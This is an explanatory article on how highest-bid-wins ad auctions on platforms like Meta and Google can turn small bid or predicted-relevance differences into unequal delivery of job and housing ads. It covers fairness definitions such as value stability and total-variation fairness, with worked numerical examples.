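# How highest-bid-wins ad auctions turn small bid differences into unequal ad delivery

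## How does an ad auction choose which ad a person sees?

An online platform uses an ad auction to decide which ad to show a particular person at a particular moment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs an auction whenever someone scrolls towards an ad slot in their feed, and Google runs one with every search. Each auction sells an impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. Software scores the competing ads in a fraction of a second, and in the usual design, the highest-bid-wins rule gives the whole slot to the ad with the largest score.

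Computer scientists, civil rights groups and US regulators are interested in the highest-bid-wins rule because it applies to ads for jobs and housing as well as ads for consumer products. Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg (2022) point out in *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* that auctions of this kind can discriminate between people even when the bids and the platform's relevance scores do not.

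### One impression from start to finish

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how ads are selected on Meta's platforms. An advertiser starts with a business objective, such as website visits or app downloads, then chooses an audience and uploads the ad. The advertiser also sets a budget. The audience can be broad (an age range, a place, a language) or fairly narrow (people with certain interests, or people who have already visited the advertiser's site). Each time someone using the app nears an ad slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose chosen audience includes that person and enters them in an auction. Each ad gets a score, which Meta calls its total value, and the ad with the highest total value is shown.

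Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for the score:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a purchase or a completed application form. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to take that action. The quality score is Meta's rating of the ad itself, based on factors such as how often viewers hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

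Suppose a recruitment agency and a shoe shop both have this person in their audience. The figures are hypothetical, with the quality score expressed in money so that the sum makes sense.

| Ad | Bid per action | Estimated action rate | Bid × rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency | $12.00 | 1.5% | $0.18 | $0.02 | $0.20 |
| Shoe shop | $4.00 | 5% | $0.20 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

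The shop wins with a bid one third the size of the agency's because Meta's models give this person a higher probability of buying shoes than of applying for a job. Instagram explains on a help page that the ad with the highest total value wins, so the highest bidder sometimes loses. It adds that Meta "may make adjustments that could affect auction outcomes and prices".

"Highest bid wins" is therefore a slightly loose name. Ads compete mostly on the product in the fourth column, which is what showing this ad to this person is worth to the advertiser. Chawla and colleagues call the equivalent quantity in their model the effective value, which is the advertiser's value for a click multiplied by the component of the click probability that is due to the ad. The shoe shop values this impression at 20 cents, regardless of what it would pay for a sale.

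### Who sets the bid

On Meta's platforms, the advertiser usually sets a budget and a goal, and Meta does the bidding. Meta's *Bid Strategy*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, lists four options. Under the option without any cap, Meta "automatically bids on your behalf" and raises the bid as needed to get results. The other three, which Meta groups as manual bidding, let the advertiser set a target cost per result, a minimum return on spending or a maximum bid. Even when the advertiser sets a maximum, Meta still chooses the bid in each auction and promises only not to exceed that limit. Meta does not guarantee that it will keep to a target cost.

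An advertiser's bid in each auction depends on its goal as well as the amount it enters. Meta's *Bidding overview*, also from June 2026, says the company combines the advertiser's strategy, the amount entered and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid". An advertiser who enters $10 and asks for app installs is offering about $10 for each install. If Meta predicts a 1% chance that one person will install the app and a 0.5% chance that another will, the same $10 is worth 10 cents in the first person's auction and 5 cents in the second's. The advertiser has expressed no preference between the two people and may not know that either exists. Meta says it uses the goal "to decide which people get your ad".

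The "bids" in an auction are therefore largely machine predictions. Imana and colleagues go further and say that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms of the formula, and that advertisers cannot see them. Advertisers still have some influence. Meta's *Bid multipliers and value rules* describes a tool for adjusting bids for chosen audiences, which is replacing an older one that Meta will withdraw in 2027. For housing, job and credit ads in the United States, Meta also adjusts the bid through its Variance Reduction System, to bring the make-up of the ad's audience closer to that of the people eligible to see it.

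The models that make these predictions have grown very large. Meta (2026) reports that since the last quarter of 2025 it has run a ranking model on Instagram that can scale to about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns from data) and works within roughly a tenth of a second. The model processes a person's long record of behaviour once per request and reuses the result for every candidate ad, whereas earlier models evaluated each pairing of a person with an ad separately. Meta credits it with a 3% rise in conversions (the purchases, sign-ups and other actions that advertisers want) and a 5% rise in the rate of clicks among the people it served. These figures measure gains in prediction by the results advertisers pay for, and don't show who stopped seeing which ads.

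### Targeting and delivery

The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, which is called targeting. The platform then decides which of those people see it, a step called delivery.

Ad delivery matters because budgets are nearly always too small for an ad to reach its whole audience. Meta's developer guide gives settings for spending about $10 per 1,000 daily unique views. At that price, $100 buys about 10,000 impressions. If the advertiser targets all the adults in a city of a million, at most about 1% of the audience can see the ad, and fewer if some people see it twice. The advertiser has not specified which people these should be, so the auction determines who sees the ad, one impression at a time.

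The first reforms dealt with targeting. Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations, Meta stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from selecting people by age or gender, and required any area they targeted to have a radius of at least 15 miles. These rules stop an employer from excluding women on purpose, but they don't address cases where the employer includes everyone and the platform shows the ad mostly to men. Imana and colleagues note that such skew, a demographic difference between the people who see an ad and a comparison audience, can appear even when the advertiser's targeting is neutral.

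Meta accepts that this is possible and gives an example. If women have had fewer role models in physics, they may express less interest in physics careers, and a system that chooses ads based on interests could reproduce that difference in the ads people see. The prediction might be perfectly accurate in that case. Delivery could also differ because the prediction is wrong for one group, or because other advertisers compete harder for some people than for others. In the last case, the job ad's own score could be identical for everybody. All three causes operate during delivery, so removing the age or gender menu from the advertiser's screen does not address them.

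### What the winner pays

The payment rule affects what advertisers are willing to bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that values an impression at 20 cents and bids 20 cents gains nothing by winning, so it has a reason to bid less and to guess how much less would still win. In a second-price auction, the winner pays only the smallest amount that would still have won. The shoe shop in the example needed a total value of 20 cents to match the agency's. With a quality score of 3 cents and an action rate of 5%, a bid of $3.40 would have been enough, so under a second-price rule the shop would pay at the rate of $3.40 per sale instead of $4.

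According to *Targeting Information in Ad Auction Mechanisms* (2026), search engines and retailers' sites typically sell ads through the generalized second-price auction, a version of the second-price auction for pages with several ad slots. Google explains in its help pages that an advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear the platform's thresholds and beat the ad ranked just below. Open exchanges for display ads, such as banners on news sites, have mostly switched to first-price auctions.

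Economists call an auction truthful if an advertiser can never do better than by bidding its real value. The single-slot second-price auction is truthful because bidding above that value only adds wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding below it only loses profitable wins. The generalized version for several slots is not truthful. An auction can also be truthful without always choosing the highest bid. Chawla and colleagues explain that payments can make an auction truthful exactly when a higher value never lowers an ad's expected clicks. With one slot and a given chance of a click, this means that a higher value never lowers the ad's probability of being shown.

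The reasoning is short. Write x(b) for the probability that an ad wins with bid b, and charge it

p(b) = b·x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

An advertiser with true value v who bids b expects to gain v·x(b) − p(b). Bidding v instead changes that gain by the integral of x(z) − x(b) from b to v. If x never falls as the bid rises, this change is never negative, whether b is above or below v, so the advertiser can't do better than bidding its true value. If x did fall somewhere, a lower bid would give a better chance of winning. At any price where a low-value advertiser would prefer the better chance, a high-value advertiser would prefer it even more and would understate its value to get it.

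Under the highest-bid-wins rule with a rival bid of 18 cents, the probability x is 0 for bids below 18 cents and 1 for bids above it. The formula then gives a payment of 18 cents for any winning bid, as in the second-price rule. A rule that gave an ad a 50% chance of appearing at one bid and a 60% chance at a somewhat higher bid would also pass the test, with different payments.

In an earlier version of its developer guide, *Bidding Overview*, Meta advised advertisers to "Bid your true value"; in the current version, it asks for the maximum they are willing to pay. The match between bid and value is still an idealisation, because the basic theory treats each auction separately and ignores budgets. An advertiser with a fixed budget may want to bid below its value to make the money last.

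### Why platforms give the slot to the top score

If many rules are compatible with honest bidding, platforms need another reason to choose highest-bid-wins. The usual reason is social welfare, which in auction theory means only the total value to advertisers of the ads shown. For a single slot, it is the sum of each ad's value multiplied by the probability of showing it. In the example, always showing the shoe ad yields 20 cents of welfare per impression, always showing the job ad yields 18 cents, and tossing a coin between them yields 19. Moving any probability from the higher-value ad to the lower-value one reduces the sum, so the highest-bid-wins rule maximises it. For several slots, Chawla and colleagues show that the best arrangement is to rank ads by effective value and fill the slots from the top.

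Google makes the same case to advertisers in *About the Display Network ad auction*, which says that opportunities go to the advertisers "that value that opportunity most". The platform also has an interest in this, since it can charge more for a slot that is worth more to the winner.

The definition counts the viewer only as someone who might click. Meta says its auction seeks the most total value for people as well as advertisers, and the quality score does partly account for the viewer's interests. (Meta's auction therefore maximises the total-value score, which can differ slightly from advertisers' welfare.) But the sum still leaves out what a job would be worth to the person who never saw the ad. When the agency lost by 3 cents, the auction had no way to register whether the viewer was looking for work.

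### Where Google Search departs from the rule

Google's search auction partly resembles Meta's. In the example in Google's *The ad auction*, a man searches for "pizza delivery". The system finds ads with matching keywords, drops those that are ineligible or of too low quality, and orders the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which depends on the bid, the ad's quality and the context of the search. Ads must also meet minimum scores to appear. Search Engine Land's *What is RGSP* illustrates this with five ads scoring 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. If the minimum is 40 to appear above the ordinary results and 8 to appear below them, the first two ads go above, the next two go below and the last does not appear.

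Google tells advertisers that two ads with similar ranks competing for the same position will each have "a similar opportunity to win", and that the stronger ad becomes more likely to win as the gap widens. Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google includes *AQER Notes* (Wang, 2019), an internal record of a Google meeting, which describes a mechanism that sometimes swaps two ads when their scores are close. The listed advantages include avoiding a "winner takes all" problem. One participant added that showing ads out of their usual order would help Google separate how attractive an ad is from the effect of its position on the page. At the trial, Google vice-president Adam Juda explained that without the swaps, Amazon would always win.

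The Justice Department saw the swaps as a way for Google to raise revenue, because an advertiser who wants to be safe from a swap has to bid well above the runner-up. According to Search Engine Land, another Google executive confirmed at the trial that the practice increases revenue. Neither side was arguing about fairness to the people who see the ads, but Google, a very large platform, already runs an auction in which two nearly equal ads can share a position over many searches.

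Outsiders may learn more about how that auction changes. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the antitrust case requires Google to report certain changes in its search text ad auction to the plaintiffs and a technical committee. Google must also either disclose each change publicly or explain why it doesn't have to. It doesn't have to report experiments on a fraction of its traffic, but it must report the changes that result from them.

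## How does a small difference in bids become a large difference in ads?

In a highest-bid-wins auction, the winning ad gets the whole slot, whether it wins by a cent or by ten dollars. Two people whom advertisers value almost equally can therefore see different ads. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) illustrates this with two job ads, A and B, and two people, Alice and Bob, who have similar education and work experience but belong to different ethnic groups. Because of slight differences in their profiles, advertiser A values Alice slightly more than B does, and B values Bob slightly more than A does. The figures below are hypothetical.

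| Person | Value to advertiser A | Value to advertiser B | Ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $1.01 | $1.00 | A |
| Bob | $1.00 | $1.01 | B |

Each advertiser's values for the two people differ by only 1%, but Alice always sees ad A and Bob always sees ad B. If ad B is for a much better job, Alice misses it because of a one-cent difference in bids. An auditor who looked at only one advertiser's bids would find almost nothing to object to.

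### Value stability

Chawla and Jagadeesan propose a condition, value stability, that rules out such jumps. It builds on individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar for the purpose at hand should be treated similarly. An auction is value stable if two people whom every advertiser values similarly also receive similar allocations. A person's allocation is the list of probabilities that the platform shows them each competing ad.

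To apply the condition, compare each advertiser's value for one person with its value for the other, and call the largest ratio λ. For Alice and Bob, λ is 1.01. If v and v′ are the lists of values for the two people, and aᵢ is the probability of showing ad i, the auction must satisfy

|aᵢ(v) − aᵢ(v′)| ≤ f(λ) for every ad i.

Someone, such as a regulator or the platform, has to choose the limit f. It equals 0 when λ is 1, so identical values must lead to identical allocations. As the values move apart, it rises towards 1, which permits any difference. Chawla and Jagadeesan mostly use the family f(λ) = 1 − λ^(−2ℓ), in which a smaller ℓ makes the limit stricter. With ℓ = 1, an ad's probability can differ by about 2 percentage points when the values differ by 1%, 17 points when they differ by 10%, and 75 points when one is twice the other. All three limits are below the 100-point difference between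 Alice and Bob.

The highest-bid-wins rule breaks every limit of this kind except one that allows any difference at all. Suppose the two advertisers' values are (√λ, 1) for Alice and (1, √λ) for Bob, for any λ above 1. Each advertiser's two values differ by a factor of √λ, which is less than λ, so the condition allows a difference in probability of at most f(λ). But Alice sees ad A with probability 1 and Bob sees it with probability 0, so the difference is 1 however close λ is to 1. The table above shows the case λ = 1.0201, and an advantage of a thousandth of a cent would give the same result.

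Value stability protects viewers but not advertisers. An auction that showed ad A to both Alice and Bob every time would satisfy it, even if advertiser B's bids were almost as high. The condition also applies to each ad separately, so, as Chawla and Jagadeesan point out, small differences can add up across ads. If Alice were 1 percentage point less likely than Bob to see each of 20 well-paid job ads, every ad could satisfy the condition, but her total chance of seeing a well-paid job ad would be 20 points lower.

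### From two people to two groups

The effect can also apply to groups. For example, an employer and a retailer might compete for an audience with equal numbers of men and women, with one ad slot per person. The employer bids $1.00 for everyone. The retailer's bids average $0.98 for men and $1.02 for women.

If the retailer bids the same amount for all people of the same gender, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. In practice its bids vary, because people of the same gender differ in what they buy and browse. If the bids within each gender follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, the probability of seeing the job ad is Φ(0.02/σ) for a man and Φ(−0.02/σ) for a woman, where Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal distribution below z.

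| Standard deviation of the retailer's bids | Men who see the job ad | Women who see the job ad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| $0.02 | 84% | 16% |
| $0.10 | 58% | 42% |
| $0.50 | 52% | 48% |

In every row, the retailer's bids for women are its bids for men shifted up by 4 cents. The effect of this shift depends on how many auctions are close, because it changes the winner only where the retailer would otherwise have bid between $0.96 and $1.00, just below the employer. When σ is $0.02, 68% of the bids for men lie in that range, which accounts for the whole 68-point difference between the 84% of men and the 16% of women the employer reaches. When σ is $0.50, only 3% do. An employer that bid $1.30 when σ was $0.10 would avoid nearly all the close auctions and reach more than 99% of both groups.

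An employer that bid only $0.70 would also avoid most close auctions, but 79% of the few people who saw its ad would be men. The ad would reach about 0.26% of men and 0.07% of women, a difference of about a fifth of a percentage point. When dozens of ads compete for each slot, the average ad loses nearly every auction it enters, so its audience can be very uneven even when two groups' chances of seeing it differ by only a fraction of a percentage point.

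### Repeated impressions

People see many ads in a week, and the effect of repetition depends on why the retailer's bids vary. The bids might vary between people, with the retailer always bidding more for certain women than for others. Ten impressions for the same person would then all go to the same advertiser. With σ at $0.02, 84% of men and 16% of women would see the job ad all ten times, and everyone else would never see it.

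Bids might instead vary from moment to moment, depending on the hour or on what someone has just been reading. Each impression is then a new draw. With σ at $0.02, a woman has an 82% chance of seeing the job ad at least once in ten impressions, and with σ at $0.10, above 99%. A man's chance rounds to 100% in both cases. The job ad's reach among men and women becomes more equal, but the number of impressions does not. With σ at $0.10, men see the job ad an average of 5.8 times in ten impressions and women 4.2 times. If someone needs to see an ad only once, a gap that persists across impressions does much more harm than one that changes with each impression.

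### Budget pacing

Platforms also adjust bids to make an advertiser's budget last. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) describes a widely used method in which software multiplies the advertiser's value for every impression by the same pacing multiplier, between 0 and 1. The software lowers the multiplier when the campaign is spending too fast and raises it when spending falls behind.

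Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling*, updated in November 2025, describes a similar default in which Meta enters an ad in every relevant auction and adjusts the bid over the day. OpenAI's *Budget pacing* says that delivery in the company's Ads Manager may slow when a campaign with a total budget spends ahead of pace.

A common multiplier preserves the ratio between an advertiser's bids for men and women, but it raises or lowers both relative to rival bids, which can remove a near-tie. In the version of the example with no variation, a 3% cut would lower the retailer's bids to about $0.95 for men and $0.99 for women, and the employer would win every auction.

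Pacing can also bring bids close together when advertisers' values are far apart. An employer might value every impression at $2.00, while the retailer bids $0.98 for men and $1.02 for women. The audience is 500 men and 500 women, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Reaching everyone would cost the employer $1,000, but it has only $490, so the pacing software lowers its bid until spending fits the budget. At any bid between $0.98 and $1.02, the employer wins all 500 men at $0.98 each and spends its full $490. No woman sees the job ad, although the employer values impressions on women as highly as those on men and about twice as highly as the retailer does.

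This outcome is good for the employer by the usual measure because, as Afiouni and Kroer explain, pacing in a second-price auction selects the impressions with the most value per dollar. If the platform instead kept the $2.00 bid and entered the employer in a random 49% of the auctions, the same $490 would buy about 490 impressions, split evenly between men and women. Pacing by bid gets the employer ten more impressions, but 245 fewer women see the ad. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which examines delivery in a real campaign promoting resources for small business owners, warns more generally that advertisers with limited budgets may fail to reach the more expensive users when platforms optimise for cost.

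Meta also lets advertisers turn pacing off. The ad then enters every eligible auction at its full maximum bid, and the budget may run out before the day ends. In the example, the ad would reach men and women equally if both were equally likely to be online early.

The complete split also depends on the employer's bid staying between $0.98 and $1.02. If the bid varied evenly between $0.90 and $1.10 over the day, the employer would win 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Afiouni and Kroer show that pacing systems, which react to one another through prices, settle into a single steady state under certain conditions, including having enough comparable bidders for each type of impression. Their analysis suggests that pacing may be unstable where one advertiser wins by a wide margin and much weaker rivals set the price, so the bid of an employer with a $2.00 value may not stay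 steady.

### Frequency caps

Advertisers can also cap how often one person sees their ads. Google, for example, lets them set daily, weekly or monthly caps for display ads (*Frequency capping*). If the retailer in the example with no variation had a cap of three impressions a week, a woman with ten slots would see the retailer's ad three times and then start seeing the job ad. Men and women would then both see the job ad, but women would see it later and fewer times.

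This only helps people who use the site enough to reach the cap. A woman with two slots a week would still never see the job ad. The employer must also be the next-highest bidder. If ten retailers each bid $1.02 for women and had a cap of three, they could fill 30 of a woman's slots before the employer won one.

### Small gaps in predicted relevance

The gap between an advertiser's bids for two people can come entirely from the platform's predictions. Suppose an employer offers to pay $20 per job application, and the platform predicts a 5.1% chance that Bob will apply and a 4.9% chance that Alice will. The employer's bid is then $1.02 for Bob and $0.98 for Alice. If a retailer bids $1.00 for each of them, Bob sees the employer's ad and Alice sees the retailer's, just as if the employer had chosen to bid 4% more for Bob.

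Small gaps can also compound. If an advertiser's value per click is 2% higher for one person than for another, and the predicted click rate is 2% higher too, the gap in the auction is just over 4%. Google ranks display ads by campaign goals and a quality score as well as bids, so a small difference in any of these can decide the winner.

For the same reason, when Chawla and colleagues extend value stability to auctions that use click rates, they measure similarity by effective value, which is value multiplied by click rate. Two people count as similar only if their effective values are close for every ad, so the guarantee doesn't cover two equally qualified people with very different predicted click rates. They would prefer a guarantee that depended only on how much advertisers value the two people, but they explain that an auction has to use click rates to achieve reasonable social welfare.

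*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simplifies the problem by leaving out the details of the auction, on the grounds that the platform both designs it and places the bids. It treats ad delivery as a yes-or-no decision about whether to show a job or housing ad in each slot where the ad competes. Under such a rule, a tiny change in the prediction makes no difference to most people, but it can determine whether someone close to the threshold sees the ad.

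### The same effect in rankings

Search results and lists of job candidates have a milder version of the problem. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who run the search would find that applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance, the standard method, puts all the men above all the women.

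Employers pay less attention to applicants further down the list. Singh and Joachims use a common assumption that the applicant in position j receives exposure of 1/log(1 + j). They report that the women receive 30% less exposure than the men, but their formula gives 45% less. With base-2 logarithms, average exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women. The 30% may come from the difference between these averages, which is 0.32. The average difference in relevance is only 0.03, which they note could come from 3% of employers being biased against women.

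If the website put the six applicants in a new random order for each employer, all of them would get equal exposure on average. The list would be only about 0.8% less useful to employers, if we use the same formula and weight each applicant's relevance by exposure.

More accurate predictions would not remove the effect. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out that even a system with perfect knowledge of relevance has to put items in some order, which turns small differences in relevance into separate positions. It proposes judging a system by the exposure each item gets over many rankings rather than in a single one.

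In these rankings, the people who lose exposure are the applicants on the list, whereas in ad delivery they are the viewers. Losing also reduces exposure less in a ranking than in an auction for a single ad slot. The applicant in sixth place still gets 36% of the exposure of the one in first place, while an ad that comes second for the slot gets none.

### A test on Yahoo's search auctions

Chawla and Jagadeesan looked for the Alice and Bob pattern in real bids from a 2002–2003 Yahoo data set, which covers the 1,000 top search queries and records bids in 15-minute steps. The data set has no information about individual users, so they used each keyword in place of a person. They kept keywords with at least two bids, treated all the bids on a keyword within 15 minutes as one auction, and divided the data into 11 one-month periods.

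Chawla and Jagadeesan then compared pairs of keywords from the same month that shared most of their bidders. They required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.67, meaning that at least 67% of the advertisers bidding on either keyword bid on both. They sorted the pairs into bands according to the largest ratio between a shared advertiser's bids on the two keywords. In the closest band, no shared advertiser's bids differed by more than about 10%.

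In every band and every month, at least 30% of keyword pairs had completely different winners under the highest-bid-wins rule. Even in the closest band, an advertiser that bid almost the same amount on both keywords often won one outright and got nothing on the other. The alternative rules that Chawla and Jagadeesan tested on the same bids gave much smaller differences.

Some of these switches may have a different cause. Chawla and Jagadeesan compared bids and allocations only for advertisers that bid on both keywords. If four advertisers each bid the same amount on both keywords, but a fifth bid on only one and won it, the pair could count as a complete switch. The measure can also miss switches, because a pair counts as unchanged if each keyword's winner bid only on that keyword.

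A larger problem is that bids in this market were a poor guide to how much advertisers valued a click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids from the same source and period. At the time, Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, generally charged winners their own bid. Edelman and Ostrovsky describe two advertisers, one who values a click at $0.60 and another who values it at $0.80. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The first advertiser then drops to the minimum of $0.05, the second drops to $0.06, and the bids start climbing again. Some advertisers used software that did this automatically. Edelman and Ostrovsky found the resulting "sawtooth" pattern in most keywords and most time periods.

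During such a bidding war, the two leading bids are often a cent apart, and the advertiser that values the top position most holds it only half the time. Two snapshots of the same keyword, taken at random moments, would have different winners about half the time, even if no advertiser's value had changed. The payment rule therefore probably caused some of the switches in the Yahoo test. Chawla and Jagadeesan acknowledge that they are working with bids, and call the property they measured "bid-stability".

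The test also overstates the losing advertiser's loss. Overture's pages listed several ads, and Edelman and Ostrovsky use an estimate that an ad in second place was 77.7% as likely to be clicked as one in first. By that estimate, an ad that fell from first to second place lost about 22% of its clicks, whereas the test counts it as losing all of them.

Yahoo's ranking ignored click rates, so the data contain none of the personal predictions that now drive ad delivery. Yahoo also replaced the keywords with arbitrary identifiers, so we can't tell whether two keywords with similar bids both concerned jobs or were unrelated. The 30% figure is good evidence that near-equal bids often produced different winners in a real market, but we can't use it to estimate how often two similar people see different job ads on Instagram.

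The top ad kept changing often after search engines moved away from first-price auctions. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top ad for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. The median time an ad stayed on top was 14 minutes on both sites. Such fast changes make lasting differences in who sees which ad less likely, because two people who search for the same term several times in a day will probably each see both competing ads. Two groups of people will keep seeing different ads only if the gap in bids keeps favouring the same ad for the same group, and checking this requires data on who saw the ads.

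## Can every advertiser bid fairly and the outcome still be unfair?

Yes, the outcome can still be unfair under individual fairness, the definition most researchers on this question use, which requires treating similar people similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made this principle precise in *Fairness Through Awareness*, and advertising was one of their motivating examples. In 2010 the Wall Street Journal had described a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which Capital One used to decide which credit cards to show them. This raised the concern that members of minorities would be guided towards worse cards, an illegal practice known as steering.

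### What counts as a fair bid

Individual fairness starts from a task, such as showing a job ad, and a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y. A distance of 0 means that the two are equivalent for this task, and 1 means that they are as different as possible. A system is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where M(x) is the list of probabilities of the possible outcomes for x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If Alice and Bob are 0.05 apart for a job ad and Bob sees it 30% of the time, Alice must see it between 25% and 35% of the time.

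Bids are amounts of money, so they need a different test. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, propose a bid-ratio condition, under which an advertiser's bids on two people may differ only by a factor that depends on the distance between them:

1/f(d) ≤ (bid on x)/(bid on y) ≤ f(d).

At distance 0 the factor is 1, so the bids must be identical. At distance 1 there is no limit. For distances in between, the paper mostly uses f(d) = ((1 + d)/(1 − d))^(1/l), where a larger l makes the condition stricter.

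| Distance between two people | Higher bid may exceed lower by (l = 1) | Higher bid may exceed lower by (l = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 200% | 32% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The condition uses a ratio instead of a fixed limit in cents because a difference of a few cents is small relative to a $5 bid but large relative to a one-cent bid.

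In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, two employers bid $1.01 and $1.00. With l = 1, those bids pass this test even if the distance between Alice and Bob is only 0.005. Individual fairness then allows their chances of seeing ad A to differ by up to half a percentage point, but under the highest-bid-wins rule they differ by 100 percentage points.

### Two fair systems and one slot

An auction that responded more gently to small differences in bids would fix that case. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows a second problem, which doesn't depend on the highest-bid-wins rule. In the paper's model, two advertisers want the same slot, and each uses a partly random system to decide whether to bid on a given person. If only one bids, its ad appears. If both bid, a tie-breaking rule picks the winner. The rule can favour one advertiser, use a coin toss or vary from person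 to person.

Each advertiser's task has its own distance, because two people who are equally qualified for a job may differ in how likely they are to buy household goods. Dwork and Ilvento call the outcome multiple-task fair if it is individually fair for every ad, judged by the distance for that ad's category:

|pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(y)| ≤ dⱼ(x, y) for every ad i in category j,

where pᵢ(x) is the probability that person x sees ad i.

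Their theorem requires both distances to be non-trivial, meaning that for each task, at least one pair of people is neither equivalent nor completely different. Then for any tie-breaking rule, there are two systems that are individually fair on their own but violate multiple-task fairness when they compete. This doesn't mean that every pair of fair systems fails.

The simplest version of the proof uses two people, Alice and Bob, who are equivalent for one task but not for the other. Suppose a retailer wins whenever it and an employer both bid. If the retailer bids on a person with probability p and the employer with probability p′, the person sees the job ad only when the employer bids and the retailer doesn't, which has probability (1 − p)p′. Alice and Bob are equally qualified for the job, so p′ is the same for both. The gap between their chances of seeing the job ad is p′ multiplied by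 the difference in p. This gap is above zero whenever the employer sometimes bids and the retailer bids on Alice and Bob with different probabilities, which it is entitled to do.

For example, the retailer might bid on Alice 60% of the time and on Bob 20%, because Alice and Bob are 0.4 apart as buyers of household goods. The employer bids on each of them 50% of the time.

| If both advertisers bid | Alice sees the job ad | Bob sees the job ad | Gap allowed | Actual gap |
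|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer wins | 20% | 40% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Coin toss | 35% | 45% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Employer wins | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 points |

Giving the job ad priority solves the problem here, but other fair systems fail under that rule. Suppose Bob is better qualified than Alice, with a distance of 0.4 between them, and the employer bids on him 50% of the time and on her 10%. The retailer's ad then reaches Alice 54% of the time and Bob 10%. That gap is 44 points, but their distance as shoppers allows only 40. A regulator who cares about fairness in job ads but not in ads for household goods might accept the larger gap.

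Dwork and Ilvento also ran a simulation to see how common such failures are. They gave 100 imaginary students random levels of suitability for a seminar and, independently, for a free pizza lunch at the same time. Each student could receive at most one invitation. They computed fair invitation probabilities for each event separately, then combined the two. When pizza always took precedence, about 20% of pairs of students had chances of a seminar invitation that differed by more than their suitability allowed. The average excess was 7 percentage points, and the worst pair in each run exceeded its limit by an average of 39 points. When a coin toss decided instead, the excesses were about half as large but affected both events, occurring in 20.5% of pairs for pizza and 14% for the seminar.

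These percentages depend on an invented population and on invitation systems designed to favour the most suitable students as strongly as fairness allows, so they aren't estimates for any real platform. They do suggest that violations are too common and too large for a small tolerance to eliminate.

One of Dwork and Ilvento's remedies is to pick the ad before looking at the person. The platform draws an ad at random, with the same odds for everyone, and then runs only that advertiser's system. With even odds, the job ad in the example reaches Alice and Bob 25% of the time each. That is 5 percentage points more for Alice than when the retailer wins ties, and 15 fewer for Bob. The slot also goes empty more often, 45% of the time for Alice instead of 20%.

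### Ads for parents and ads for jobs

Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan distinguish two ways that fair bids can lead to unfair delivery. One occurs when ads from different categories compete. Suppose two software engineers are equally qualified but only one has children. An employer bids $1.00 on each. A toy shop bids $1.50 on the parent and $0.20 on the other engineer, which is fair if parents and non-parents are completely different as toy buyers. Under the highest-bid-wins rule, the parent never sees the job ad and the other engineer always does.

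Neither auction is close, so a tiny difference in bids doesn't explain the result. Even if the platform showed each ad with probability proportional to its bid, the parent would see the job ad only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for the other engineer. Value stability does not rule out this gap, because the toy shop values the two people very differently.

The employer can't easily correct the gap either, because it would have to know who the parents are to bid more for them. Dwork and Ilvento point out that employers are unlikely to have data on parental status and may be forbidden to collect it, while a toy shop can legitimately target parents.

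### Many small gaps in one category

The other way the outcome can be unfair, as mentioned earlier, is that small gaps add up across ads of the same kind. Suppose Alice and Bob are 0.02 apart for job ads, and 40 job ads compete for one slot.

| Ads | Bob's chance of seeing each | Alice's chance of seeing each | Bob's total | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 well-paid jobs | 4% | 2% | 80% | 40% |
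| 20 badly paid jobs | 1% | 3% | 20% | 60% |

No single ad has a gap of more than 2 points, so the outcome is multiple-task fair. But Alice is 40 points less likely than Bob to see a well-paid job. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan explain that this could happen by accident if all the employers that pay well bid slightly more for Bob and the auction makes each gap as large as it is allowed to be. An advertiser could also create the gap on purpose by entering the same job ad 20 times under different names and bidding a little less for Alice each time.

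They therefore propose total-variation fairness, which applies the limit to every set S of ads as well as to each ad alone:

|Σᵢ∈S pᵢ(x) − Σᵢ∈S pᵢ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

In the example, this would cut the 40-point gap to 2. Because the condition covers every possible set, nobody has to list in advance the features of a job that matter, such as pay or commuting time. (They also state it as a limit on the sum of the absolute differences over all ads. When both people's probabilities add up to 1, as here, that version is twice as strict.)

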